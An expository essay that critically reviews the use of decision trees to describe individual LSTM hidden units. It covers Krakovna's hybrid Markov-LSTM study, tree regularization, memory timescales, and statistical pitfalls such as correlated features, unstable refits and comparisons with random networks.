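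The study also compared the trees with a clustering of the whole hidden state, sorting the hidden-state vectors into ten clusters and colouring the text by cluster. On the Linux code, one cluster contained most indentation spaces, while another contained comments and the spaces between words. Krakovna notes that the trees tend to pick up the same features as the clusters. This is reassuring but weak confirmation, because the clusters and the trees come from the same activations. If several units respond strongly to spaces, the clusters will almost inevitably separate spaces from other characters.

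Spaces are one of the two things the hybrid's LSTM units mostly track, even though the Markov model's states already identify spaces clearly on the Penn Treebank. Krakovna suggests that the LSTM therefore has less need to learn them, so this result fits poorly with the idea behind the hybrid. A possible explanation is that the Markov model's probabilities go only to the final layer, not to the LSTM. If the LSTM's processing of letters depends on where the word starts, it still has to detect the space itself.

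### A prediction that failed

Krakovna hoped that the hybrid's units would be simpler than those of a plain LSTM, and that smaller trees would therefore be enough to describe them. She fitted a tree to every unit in 16 networks, 240 trees in all, and compared their depth and size. These are the results for all the ten-unit networks and for the twenty-unit networks trained on Linux code, with means and standard deviations over the units:

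| Text | Network | Tree depth | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | LSTM, 10 units | 5.1 ± 0.94 | 20.6 ± 5.92 |
| Penn Treebank | 10 units + 10 Markov states | 4.6 ± 0.66 | 20.8 ± 5.01 |
| Penn Treebank | 10 units + 20 Markov states | 4.3 ± 0.46 | 20.4 ± 5.06 |
| Shakespeare | LSTM, 10 units | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 19.2 ± 2.75 |
| Shakespeare | 10 units + 10 Markov states | 4.1 ± 0.83 | 17.8 ± 4.12 |
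| Linux | LSTM, 10 units | 4.3 ± 0.64 | 17.2 ± 3.6 |
| Linux | 10 units + 10 Markov states | 4.8 ± 0.98 | 18.8 ± 3.74 |
| Linux | 10 units + 20 Markov states | 4.7 ± 0.78 | 19.4 ± 4.7 |
| Linux | LSTM, 20 units | 4.85 ± 0.85 | 19.2 ± 4.2 |
| Linux | 20 units + 10 Markov states | 4.8 ± 0.92 | 19.7 ± 5.15 |
| Linux | 20 units + 20 Markov states | 4.75 ± 0.77 | 21 ± 4.64 |

In eight of the ten comparisons between a hybrid and a plain LSTM with the same number of units, the hybrid's trees were slightly larger on average. Across all 16 networks, the average depth was between 4.1 and 5.1 and the average size between 17.2 and 21.1.

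Krakovna concludes that the differences are not significant because the means are within two standard deviations of each other. This test is too lenient, since these standard deviations measure how much individual units vary, and an average over ten units is more precise. But a stricter test leads to much the same conclusion. The average tree sizes for the ten-unit LSTM and the first Linux hybrid differ by 1.6, or about 0.9 standard errors if the units count as independent. The clearest result in the hybrid's favour is the fall in depth from 5.1 to 4.3 on the Penn Treebank, which is about 2.3 standard errors. One gap this large is not very surprising among twenty such comparisons of depth or size, and the trees' average size barely changed.

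"Size" probably means the number of nodes, counting both questions and leaves. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, which is always odd, so the sizes of ten trees must add up to an even number. The total is even for all eight of the ten-unit networks, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if odd and even totals were equally likely. On this reading, a typical tree has 9 to 11 leaves and 8 to 10 questions, few enough for a person to read.

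### Did the stopping rule set the size?

The averages are so similar that they may reflect the software rather than the units. Krakovna doesn't report her rpart settings, but if she kept the defaults, the program stopped when no further split would raise R² by at least 0.01. This setting's main role is to save computing time, according to the rpart manual on RDocumentation, and it wasn't meant to measure complexity.

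Under this rule, two trees can have the same size and very different fits. In an invented example, the first question for one unit raises R² by 0.30, and each later question adds 70% as much as the one before. For a second unit, the first question adds 0.15, and each later one adds 75% as much as the one before. In both cases the tenth question adds slightly more than 0.01 and the eleventh slightly less, so both trees stop at ten questions, or 21 nodes. But the first tree has an R² of 0.97 on the fitting data, while the second has only 0.57, leaving 43% of the variance in its unit's activation unexplained.

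The default rule guarantees only that a tree with 8 to 10 questions has an R² of at least 0.08 to 0.10 on the fitting data. So if the hybrid's units were easier to predict than the plain LSTM's, the difference might have appeared in R² rather than in tree size.

But the stopping rule can't be the whole explanation. The tree for a unit that was high on spaces and low everywhere else would stop after one split under any sensible setting. There can't have been many such units, because average tree sizes were near 20, with standard deviations of 3 to 6. Even the activations of units that focus on one feature probably vary with other things. The standard deviations also show that individual trees differ a good deal in size, so the uniformity is mainly in the averages.

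One could easily test how much the setting matters by refitting the trees with a complexity parameter of 0.001 and checking whether the hybrids and the plain LSTMs separate, or by giving every tree ten leaves and comparing R² on held-out text.

The study's most serious gap is that neither the dissertation nor the workshop papers report an R² for any tree, so readers can't tell whether the printed rules account for most of a unit's behaviour or very little of it. Krakovna also doesn't say how many units are readable. She cites Karpathy and colleagues' estimate that people can interpret about 10% of an LSTM's memory cells by eye, and presents trees as a "somewhat more systematic approach", but for her own results she refers only to "some" units and "many" units. Counting them would have required a definition of a readable tree, which she doesn't give.

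The dissertation prints only two of the 240 trees, and Krakovna replaced their unintuitive splits with dots, which a reader would want to see to judge the method. The study shows that trees fitted to every unit of a small LSTM can be short enough to read, but it doesn't establish how often they describe the units well.

### Training a network to have a small tree

The hybrid's units might not have become simpler, since nothing in the training rewarded simplicity. The loss depends only on the predictions, and an LSTM that has less to do can do it in an equally complicated way. The following year, Doshi-Velez and other colleagues addressed this in *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes et al., 2017) by adding a penalty to the loss that depends on the size of a tree, a method they call tree regularization.

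Their tree imitates the network's output, like Craven and Shavlik's. For a given set of weights, they fit a tree that predicts the network's yes-or-no answers from its inputs. They then calculate the average path length, meaning the average number of questions between the root and the leaf that an example reaches. Training minimises

```
prediction loss + λ × average path length
```

where a larger λ puts more weight on having a simple tree. They prefer path length to the number of nodes because it matches the work a person would have to do to follow the tree for a typical example. A tree that handles most patients in three questions and a few unusual ones in twelve still has a short average path.

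Training needs a gradient, and growing a tree doesn't provide one, because a small change in the network's weights either leaves the tree as it was or suddenly alters it. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of this estimate. The second network learns from up to 100 sets of weights for which they have grown the tree and measured the path length. They refresh these examples during training because old ones become less relevant as the weights change.

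Most of the tests used GRU networks, a simpler relative of the LSTM. One task used artificial sequences labeled by a known rule. Networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC near 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions, while networks with ordinary penalties on the size of their weights needed more than 25. (AUC is the chance that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.) With a strong enough penalty, the tree recovered that rule.

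For hospital data from patients with sepsis, a clinician found one tree sensible because it predicted the need for mechanical ventilation from measures of breathing. Another tree predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. This made little medical sense and led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

Wu and colleagues report how well the trees match the networks, which the 2016 study does not. This fidelity ranges from 0.81 for deaths in hospital to 0.93 for several other outcomes. These figures need careful interpretation, because a tree that always predicts "no" would also score highly if the network nearly always predicts "no".

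The 2017 paper also returns to the hybrid. A GRU combined with a hidden Markov model predicted mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88 and an average path of 28 questions, while a GRU alone needed 60 for the same AUC. This is only partly the result Krakovna had hoped for, because the path length covers just the GRU's contribution and would be zero if the Markov model made all the predictions. Anyone following the whole hybrid would also have to understand the Markov model, so the real reduction in effort is smaller than the drop from 60 questions to 28.

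Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues published a longer version of the work in 2021, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. Its definition of average path length includes a software setting, the minimum number of examples in a leaf. The authors note that a higher minimum produces a smaller tree, and they set it to 1,000 for their medical and speech data. A path length, like the sizes in Krakovna's table, can only be compared with others obtained under the same settings.

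The penalty applies to the output, not the hidden units. A short tree may describe a network's answers while its individual units remain as hard to describe as before, because many complicated activations can combine to produce a simple decision. In 2017, Wu and colleagues mentioned applying the penalty to a network's internal representations as future work. That would be closer to what Krakovna wanted from the hybrid.

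## What the tree can split on, and how far back a unit remembers

A tree can describe a unit only in terms of the features it is given. Krakovna's trees can split only on the last ten characters, so none of their rules can test whether a comment began eleven characters ago. This limit matters because a recurrent network has no fixed limit on how long it can retain information, and an LSTM's gates can hold a value in a memory cell for hundreds of steps.

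### A comment unit and a ten-character window

A hypothetical unit in a network that reads code is 1 inside comments and 0 outside. It switches on at the mark that opens a comment and off at the mark that closes it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that each mark is one character, every comment lasts 40 characters and the code between comments lasts 60. We also assume that, apart from the marks, comments and code contain the same mix of characters.

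A ten-character window includes the opening mark at 10 of the 40 positions inside a comment, and the closing mark at 10 of the 60 positions outside. The tree can get those 20 positions exactly right. The other 80 have no mark in the window, so the tree has to give them all the same prediction. Since 30 of them are inside a comment and 50 outside, the best prediction is 30/80, or 0.375:

```
squared error with no splits:      100 × 0.40 × 0.60   = 24
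squared error with the best tree:   80 × 0.375 × 0.625 = 18.75
R² = 1 − 18.75/24 = 0.22
```

Even this poor result takes 20 splits, because the tree has to test for two marks at each of ten positions. With rpart's default complexity parameter, it would stop after the ten splits on the opening mark, with an R² of 0.17. Each split on the closing mark adds only about 0.005 to R², below the default minimum of 0.01.

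If we add a yes-or-no feature for "inside a comment", the tree needs only one split to reach an R² of 1. The unit looked complicated only because the earlier features didn't include this one. A low R² may therefore reflect the choice of features rather than the unit. It could also mean that the tree is too small, which fitting a more flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same features can help rule out.

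Real comments contain more clues than these invented ones. In C code, the lines of a long comment often begin with an asterisk, and the text is mostly English. A tree would use such clues and score better than 0.22, but its rules would then test for asterisks and letters. A tree made a similar substitution in one of Wu and colleagues' artificial tasks. The correct answer depended partly on a hidden state of the process that generated the data, and this state was not among the tree's features. The tree instead checked that one observed feature was on and another was off. The hidden state turns on the first feature only half the time, so this check misses the state about half the time.

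Krakovna's finding that the Linux units "mostly track comment characters" has the same problem. A unit that responds briefly to each comment mark would produce such a tree, and so might a unit that stays on for the whole comment. With a ten-character window and no reported R², we can't tell which she found.

### How long units remember

Some memory cells hold information for far longer than ten characters. Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, even though their training procedure did not let the network directly learn dependencies longer than 100 characters. They suggest that such cells first learn from short quotations and then generalise to longer ones. They also found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none that consistently discarded its previous contents.

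Engineers test an unfamiliar system by feeding it a simple signal and recording the output, and the same method can be used to estimate a cell's memory. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) apply it to trained LSTMs in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*. They take one cell out of the network, with its input and recurrent weights, and feed it a step signal, which is 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second. The settling time is the number of steps from the jump until the output stays close to its final value, within what they call a 90% threshold window. They also feed in a sine wave and measure the size and frequency of the output.

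The link between settling time and memory is easiest to see in a memory cell whose forget gate stays at a constant value f. After the jump, the distance to the new final value is multiplied by f at each step. The cell covers 90% of the distance in 4 steps if f is 0.5, 22 steps if f is 0.9 and 230 steps if f is 0.99. The settling time therefore roughly indicates how long the window has to be. Of these three cells, a ten-character window would be long enough only for the one with f at 0.5.

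Hasani and colleagues measured 128-cell networks trained on four kinds of data. The average settling time was 5.6 steps for stock prices, 5.7 for carbon dioxide levels, 7.0 for images of digits read pixel by pixel, and 8.0 for protein sequences. They describe the protein network's cells as the fastest, although its average is the longest. Perhaps most of its cells are fast and a few are very slow, since its settling times also vary the most. None of the networks was trained on text. To check the settling times, they sorted a network's cells from fast to slow and plotted their activity on a real digit, and the slow cells did respond later. Their ablation tests checked only the measures of response size.

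Settling time has a serious weakness for choosing a window, because a step signal measures how quickly a cell responds to an input that stays on, not how long it remembers an input that has gone. The comment unit would settle one step after the input switched to the opening mark and so count as very fast, even though it can hold its value for the next 40 characters. A brief pulse followed by ordinary text would be a better test of memory. Testing the cell in isolation can also miss a memory that several cells maintain together by feeding one another.

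Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, avoid both problems by keeping the network intact and changing the text. They run the network on the second half of a long sentence twice, once after the real first half and once after a random passage from elsewhere in the book. Any difference in a unit's activation during the second half must come from the earlier text. A unit's timescale is roughly how many characters into the second half this difference takes to fall by half.

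They applied this to the top layer of a character-level LSTM, using 77 sentences from *Anna Karenina* with 25 random passages each. Of the 1,012 units they could measure, over 63% had a timescale below 3 characters and fewer than 15% had one above 10. The longest was 50 characters. The ten-character window may therefore be long enough for most units in a network like this one. But a timescale marks the point where half of the difference remains, so a unit with a timescale of 8 could still depend noticeably on characters outside the window. The results also depend on the text. In the word-level network that Chien and colleagues studied, most units had timescales near zero if the earlier passage ended with a full stop. Source code might well give longer timescales than a novel, because it has comments and brackets that stay open across many lines.

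Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, derive a condition under which a fixed window is always long enough. Suppose we start the same network from two different hidden states and feed both copies the same character. If this always shrinks the distance between the states to at most λ times what it was, for some λ below 1, the network is stable. We can then compute the hidden state from the last k characters alone, starting from zero, and be within ε of the true one as long as

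```
k ≥ log( L B / ((1 − λ) ε) ) / log(1/λ)
```

Here B is the maximum input size, and L limits how much a change in the input can move the hidden state. If L × B is 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, k is 8 for λ = 0.5, 66 for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99.

A network with the comment unit can't be stable in this sense. If one copy is inside a comment and the other is outside, the unit stays at 1 in the first and 0 in the second for as long as both read ordinary letters. No fixed window is long enough, because the comment can always be longer. Miller and Hardt also found that forcing an LSTM to be stable raised its loss on characters from the Penn Treebank from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character, but left its loss on music at 8.5. So language models may well rely on memory like the comment unit's, although the constraints Miller and Hardt imposed on the LSTM were stricter than stability requires,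 which could account for some of the increase.

### Lengthening the window

For the invented comment unit, a longer window does eventually work:

| Window | Positions with no mark in the window (inside / outside) | Best R² | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 30 / 50 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 20 characters | 20 / 40 | 0.44 | 40 |
| 30 characters | 10 / 30 | 0.69 | 60 |
| 40 characters | 0 / 20 | 1.00 | 40 |

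A 40-character window includes the opening mark from every position inside a comment, but only because no comment is longer than 40 characters. The tree then doesn't need to test for the closing mark, though it still needs a separate test for the opening mark at each distance from 0 to 39 places back. Someone would have to read all 40 tests to discover that together they mean "inside a comment".

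A longer window gives the tree more chances to fit noise, too. Karpathy and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next character of Linux code from a fixed number of previous ones. The loss rose from 1.256 with five characters to 1.376 with six because the larger networks overfitted. A table of character-sequence statistics did better with long windows, reaching 0.889 with 20 characters, but their best recurrent network reached 0.84. Much of its advantage came on special characters that depend on distant text. Even a window twice as long as Krakovna's might be too short for a tree to model the units behind those predictions.

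### Features computed from the text so far

A better option is to summarise the past in a few features. A short script can read the text in order and track whether the current position is inside a comment or a quotation, how many brackets are open, how far along the line the position is, and how many characters have passed since the last full stop. Each of these state features can depend on text from any distance back, but the tree can test it with a single split.

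Counters are useful even though a tree can only approximate a smooth change with steps. Suppose all lines are equally long and a unit's activation falls steadily from the start of each line to the end, as it does in cells that track line length. A tree that divides the line into m equal parts has an R² of 1 − 1/m², so three splits on position give four parts and an R² of 0.94. A tree given just the ten-character window could determine the position only for the first few characters after a newline.

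The main drawback of state features is that somebody has to think of the right one. Using the window requires no assumption about what the unit tracks, whereas each state feature is a guess. If the right feature is missing, the tree will use whatever correlates with it, as in the example with asterisks. It helps to look at the steps where the tree's errors are largest, because a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the unit retains information the features leave out.

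State features also need careful definitions. In C, a slash followed by an asterisk opens a comment, but not inside a quoted string. A simple script would switch the comment feature on in both cases, while a proper parser would switch it on only for the real comment. The network may have learned either version, so it is worth giving the tree both. The feature should switch on at the asterisk, because a network that has read only the slash can't distinguish a comment from a division.

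A feature should use only text that the network has already read. Position in the line is therefore a valid feature, but the line's length is not, since it depends on where the line will end. This mistake is easy to make with grammatical features. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found that two units were mostly responsible for storing, over long distances, whether a subject was singular or plural. These two units were partly controlled by other units that track sentence structure. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activation of one of these syntax units tracks the link between the main subject and its verb across many kinds of sentence.

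To describe that syntax unit, a tree would need a feature such as "the main verb has not come yet". A grammatical parser can supply it, but parsers usually analyse whole sentences. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the main verb is "fell", so a parser given the whole sentence can mark the main verb as still to come at "raced". A network that has read only "The horse raced" will probably treat "raced" as the main verb. The tree would then seem to fit badly at that word because the feature uses words the network hasn't seen.

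### The unit's own previous value

The easiest way to give the tree a memory is to add the unit's activation at the previous step as a feature. For the comment unit, this raises R² to 0.92 with a single split on whether the previous activation was above 0.5. The unit changes at only 2 of every 100 positions, so its previous value nearly always predicts its current one. But the split only shows that the unit is on if it was already on, not how its activation relates to comments.

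The remaining 0.08 of R² depends on what makes the unit change, which is what we want to know. If the tree also splits on whether the current character is an opening or a closing mark, R² reaches 1 and the tree describes the unit well. The unit turns on at an opening mark, stays on, and turns off at a closing mark, however long the comment is. So the previous value can be a useful feature, provided the tree also splits on the inputs that make the unit change.

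This depends on how often the unit changes. If comments last 400 characters and the code between them 600, the unit's previous value alone gives an R² of 0.992. The two informative questions add only 0.004 each, so rpart leaves them out at its default settings. The tree then scores almost perfectly without explaining what makes the unit change, and this problem gets worse the longer a unit holds its value.

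There are at least two ways to check for it. The simpler one is to report the R² of the previous value alone next to that of the full tree. A stricter check is to run the tree on held-out text with its own last prediction as input in place of the unit's true previous activation. A tree that only repeats the previous value then makes the same prediction for the whole document, and its R² is zero or negative. The tree that also splits on the marks predicts the unit's activation correctly from the first mark onwards.

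A tree can also predict the change in a unit's activation instead of its level. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes each unit by its expected update after each word. For the comment unit, the expected update would be +1 for an opening mark, −1 for a closing mark and 0 for everything else, and a tree could find this with a window of one character. In real C code, though, a second opening mark inside a comment has no effect, so the change also depends on the unit's current level. The same paper reports that each word usually changes almost every unit. If so, trees fitted to changes may have to account for many small updates that have no readable pattern.

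One could also give the tree the previous values of all the units, or let it build its own memory. *POETREE* (2022) uses recurrent decision trees that pass a vector of numbers from one step to the next and use it to predict doctors' decisions. These trees matched doctors' actions as well as a version whose memory came from a recurrent network, and physicians in a survey found them easier to interpret. But the vector itself may not be interpretable, according to the paper. That would make such a tree a poor probe, because a split like "is the third memory value above 0.2?" would explain the hidden unit using another number that needs explaining.

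### A tree that leaves nothing out

We can also avoid choosing features by converting the network exactly into a tree. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called RENTT in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. It relies on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once we know which piece applies to each neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula. Each split in the tree tests which piece applies to one neuron, and each leaf contains the formula for the combination of pieces that leads to it.

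In a recurrent network, every neuron computes a new value at every time step, so the depth of the tree is the number of neurons times the number of steps. Ten ReLU neurons reading 100 characters would need 1,000 levels, and the complete tree could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰¹. RENTT makes the tree much smaller by building only the branches that the available data reach, but each of those branches is still 1,000 splits long. For ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden neurons, Monke and colleagues estimate that the method would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. A recurrent network with 100 neurons would need a tree about as deep after 100 characters.

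The questions are also hard to read, since each one compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold. With 100 possible characters, a question about the fiftieth step could involve 5,000 weights. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees are too complex to understand directly, so they use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. So far, they have implemented the method only for fully connected networks. Their derivation for recurrent networks covers plain recurrent layers without the LSTM's gates, and it can only approximate functions such as tanh, which makes the tree larger.

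A tree converted exactly from a network with a comment unit would not be limited to a window of the input, because its splits can depend on the whole sequence. But it could reproduce the unit's behaviour perfectly without having any split that a reader would recognise as being about comments.

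## How a tree can fit well and still mislead

A high R² on held-out documents shows that a tree predicts its unit well on that kind of text, but not that the tree splits on the features that drive the unit, or even that the network learned anything.

### Features that occur together

Take an invented unit that is 1 at the first eight positions of every line of code and 0 everywhere else. Every line has 40 characters, and 80% of the lines begin with eight spaces of indentation. The feature set includes "is this an indentation space?" but not the position in the line. In 100 lines the unit is on at 800 positions, and 640 of those are indentation spaces. The other 160 "on" positions fall among the remaining 3,360:

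```
squared error with no splits:  4,000 × 0.20 × 0.80   = 640
squared error with one split:  160 × 3,200 / 3,360   = 152
R² = 1 − 152/640 = 0.76
```

The tree has one readable question and fits well, and it would fit just as well on held-out files in the same style. But the unit responds to position, not indentation. If position were in the feature set, the tree would split on it, because the two features differ on lines without indentation. If every line in the corpus were indented, the tree could not distinguish the two features, however much text the corpus contained.

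The remedy is to construct inputs that do. Starting from ordinary code, one can delete the indentation from some lines and insert eight spaces into the middle of others, then run the network on the result and look at the unit:

| If the unit responds to | Start of a line with no indentation | Eight spaces in mid-line |
|---|---|---|
| position in the line | on | off |
| indentation | off | off |
| any run of spaces | off | on |

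Edited code may be odd enough to make the unit behave unusually, so it helps to check natural examples too, such as comments that a programmer has lined up with spaces. These tests show which property of the input changes the unit's activation, but ablation is needed to find out whether the network uses the unit.

The way people sample text can also create a correlation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored snippets used to score written explanations of a network's features. A rule that favoured the centre of each snippet scored 0.716 at predicting where the feature was active. A small model trained on such snippets scored 0.526 with the explanations and 0.438 without them. On natural stretches of text, its score with the explanations fell to 0.193. A tree fitted only to excerpts around a unit's highest activations could pick up similar artefacts.

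When two features are correlated, a tree's choice between them may be arbitrary. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can reflect the fitted model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. For boosted trees, they derive that the feature chosen first is overrated relative to an equally good partner by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. A single tree can exaggerate the difference more, since the partner may not appear at all.

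### Trees that change when refitted

When two candidate splits at the root are nearly tied, fitting the tree on slightly different text can change which one is chosen, and everything below it may change too. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), the new tree can have a drastically different structure and still predict equally well if the sample is large. So readers can't tell from a good R² that the printed rules are only one of several possible sets.

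A researcher can check whether the tree is stable by refitting it on bootstrap resamples, each made by randomly drawing as many documents as the original set contains, with replacement. Smaller changes to the data may fail to reveal instability. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026), one decision tree had an average instability of 0.002 when the researchers left out a single example, but 0.317 under bootstrap resampling.

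Trees are not always this fragile. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model that fits a tree at most two questions deep for each input feature. Five refits, each on 80% of the data, produced the same tree for 71% of 376 features, counting cases where all five refits made no split. Trees with ten questions have many more places to differ. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), ordinary decision trees always used the same two variables and never used two others, but their choice among the rest varied considerably between refits. Their predictions varied much less than their choice of variables.

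For a hidden unit, one could refit the tree a hundred times and report how often each feature appears at the root and how often it appears anywhere. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a program that selects features in a similar way, keeps those chosen in at least 70% of resamples. But a fixed threshold can miss correlated features. If "indentation space" is at the root in 55 refits and "the previous character is a space" is there in the other 45, neither reaches 70%, although one of them is always at the root, so it is better to report them as a pair. For splits on sets of characters, one can also count how often each character falls on the high side. The space will be there consistently, but a tilde that was included because of two chance occurrences will be there in only some refits.

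A split that recurs in every refit can be wrong. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) points out that a tree with only one split may use the same split on every sample and still be inaccurate, because fitting the data requires a deeper tree. In the indentation example, every refit would split on indentation because position was not among the features the tree could use.

### Questions that help only in pairs

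CART chooses splits greedily, without looking ahead, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a unit is 1 when either the text is inside a quotation or the line is indented, but not both (an exclusive-or), and 0 otherwise. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, the unit averages 0.5 both inside and outside quotations, and the same is true for indented and unindented lines. Splitting on either feature alone therefore doesn't reduce the error, even though splitting on both predicts the unit perfectly.

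Real features are rarely exactly balanced. If each property holds 30% of the time, a first split on either one has an R² of 0.14, easily enough for CART to find it. At 45%, the R² is only 0.0099, and CART would split first on any incidental feature with an R² of 0.02. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that on balanced exclusive-or data, CART's first split is effectively random. With two features this does little harm, because the tree can split on the other feature next if it has splits left. With a thousand irrelevant features, the tree may use up its splits before it reaches the right pair.

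Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) show in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that the number of examples a greedy tree needs to learn an exclusive-or grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number needed by the best-fitting tree grows only logarithmically. Their analysis assumes independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, an assumption they concede is unlikely to hold for any real data set. Greedy trees can usually still learn a function like x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, because x₁ and x₂ each have a visible effect on their own, and once the tree has split on them, x₃'s effect becomes visible too.

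A random forest can show that a tree is too small, but it is a poor check here because Tan and colleagues' negative result also covers greedily grown forests. A researcher can instead test pairs of features directly. Twenty yes-or-no features make only 190 pairs, and computing the R² of each combination takes four averages. Another option is an optimal-tree algorithm, which, as *Proper decision trees* (2025) explains, guarantees the best possible tree for a stated objective, unlike CART. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) notes that these algorithms have historically been hard to scale. With millions of characters and a thousand features, a researcher would probably have to run one on a sample of the text and a shortlist of features. An optimal tree is also optimal only for the data and features it gets, so it does not protect against the mistake about indentation.

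### Units that are rarely on

The same rule can look excellent or mediocre depending on how often the unit is on. Suppose a rule fires at every step when the unit is on and at 1% of the steps when it is off. Over 10,000 steps, if the unit is on half the time, the rule makes 5,000 correct detections and 50 false ones, and F1 is 0.995. If the unit is on 1% of the time, the rule makes 100 correct detections and 99 false ones, and F1 is 0.67.

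| Share of steps when the unit is on | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.503 | 0.669 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.09 |

(For R², the tree predicts the unit's average in each of its two leaves.) Accuracy barely changes, even in the last row, where ten out of eleven detections are false.

When a unit is rarely on, people often balance their data to give the tree enough examples. That is fine for fitting, but the score has to come from text with its natural proportions. F1 can also be misleadingly high when a unit is usually on. If a unit is on 90% of the time, a rule that always predicts "on" has an F1 of about 0.95, so every F1 should come with the share of steps at which the unit is on.

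*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. One test doubled the number of inputs labelled as having the property named in an explanation, by adding the label to randomly chosen inputs that lacked it. A sound score should then fall. F1 fell noticeably for 99.8% of units and correlation for 99.9%, but AUC for only 59%. When half of the test inputs came from the unit's very highest activations, correlation fell noticeably for only 60% of units. Testing mainly on a unit's top activations hides the many inputs where the rule predicts "on" but the unit is off.

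### What an untrained network would score

An untrained LSTM also responds to its recent input. With small random weights and no biases, its forget gates are near 0.5, so content from ten characters back has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. A ten-character window then covers nearly everything the unit depends on. A trained unit that holds a value throughout a long comment is harder to predict from the same window, so a tree could easily have a higher R² on the untrained network.

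Some untrained units will seem to have a meaning. Suppose, for simplicity, that a unit's activation depends only on the current character, that each character's value is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and that a sixth of the text is spaces. If the value for the space happens to be two standard deviations from the average of the others, a tree with a single split, on whether the character is a space, has an R² of 0.40. Roughly one unit in twenty would be at least that extreme, or about 25 in a layer of 500. Krakovna's description of units that "mostly track spaces" would fit them well. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did not compare their trees with trees fitted to an untrained network, so we don't know how much of what they found depends on training.

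The comparison is cheap. One builds the same network with random weights, runs it on the same text, and fits trees with the same features and settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test with B random networks:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)
```

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper applies the test to probes that predict properties of text from the layers of BERT, a language model. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions of it at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In another language model, the raw word vectors predicted the location of named places with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they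 had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers predicted location clearly better than the random ones.

The same problem occurs in research on sparse features, which are directions in activation space that a trained dictionary finds and that are active on few inputs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such features in transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters and had a language model explain them. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random transformers as for trained ones, even though the features differed. Features from random transformers tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in the later layers of trained transformers were less tied to single tokens. Random weights matched in size to the trained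 ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did, so they are the stricter control.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained transformer and froze parts of the dictionary at or near random values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. On artificial data where the true features were known, three out of four dictionary designs recovered 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. Explained variance has the same formula as R², so this is direct evidence, for dictionaries though not for trees, that a respectable R² can go with mostly wrong features.

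A finding can survive comparison with a random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw coordinates of three transformers. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. Raw coordinates are more like single hidden units than dictionary features are, which suggests that a tree probe could pass this control too. A tree that fails it can still have correct rules. For example, a unit in a random network may really be higher on spaces, even though training did not produce that pattern.

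### Shuffled targets and control tasks

Shuffling the activations tests whether the tree could have reached its score by fitting noise. A tree fitted to shuffled activations should have an R² of about zero on held-out documents, and anything higher points to a leak between the fitting and test data. But shuffling also breaks up the long runs in a unit's activations, which makes the test too easy. A stricter test keeps each document's activations in order and pairs them with the text of another document.

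One can also shuffle within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states will lead to a correct answer. Since early and late states differ in their success rates, a probe might only be detecting position. The researchers therefore trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 original probes beat them. For a character-level unit, shuffling activations among steps with the same current character would show whether the rest of the window improves the tree's predictions.

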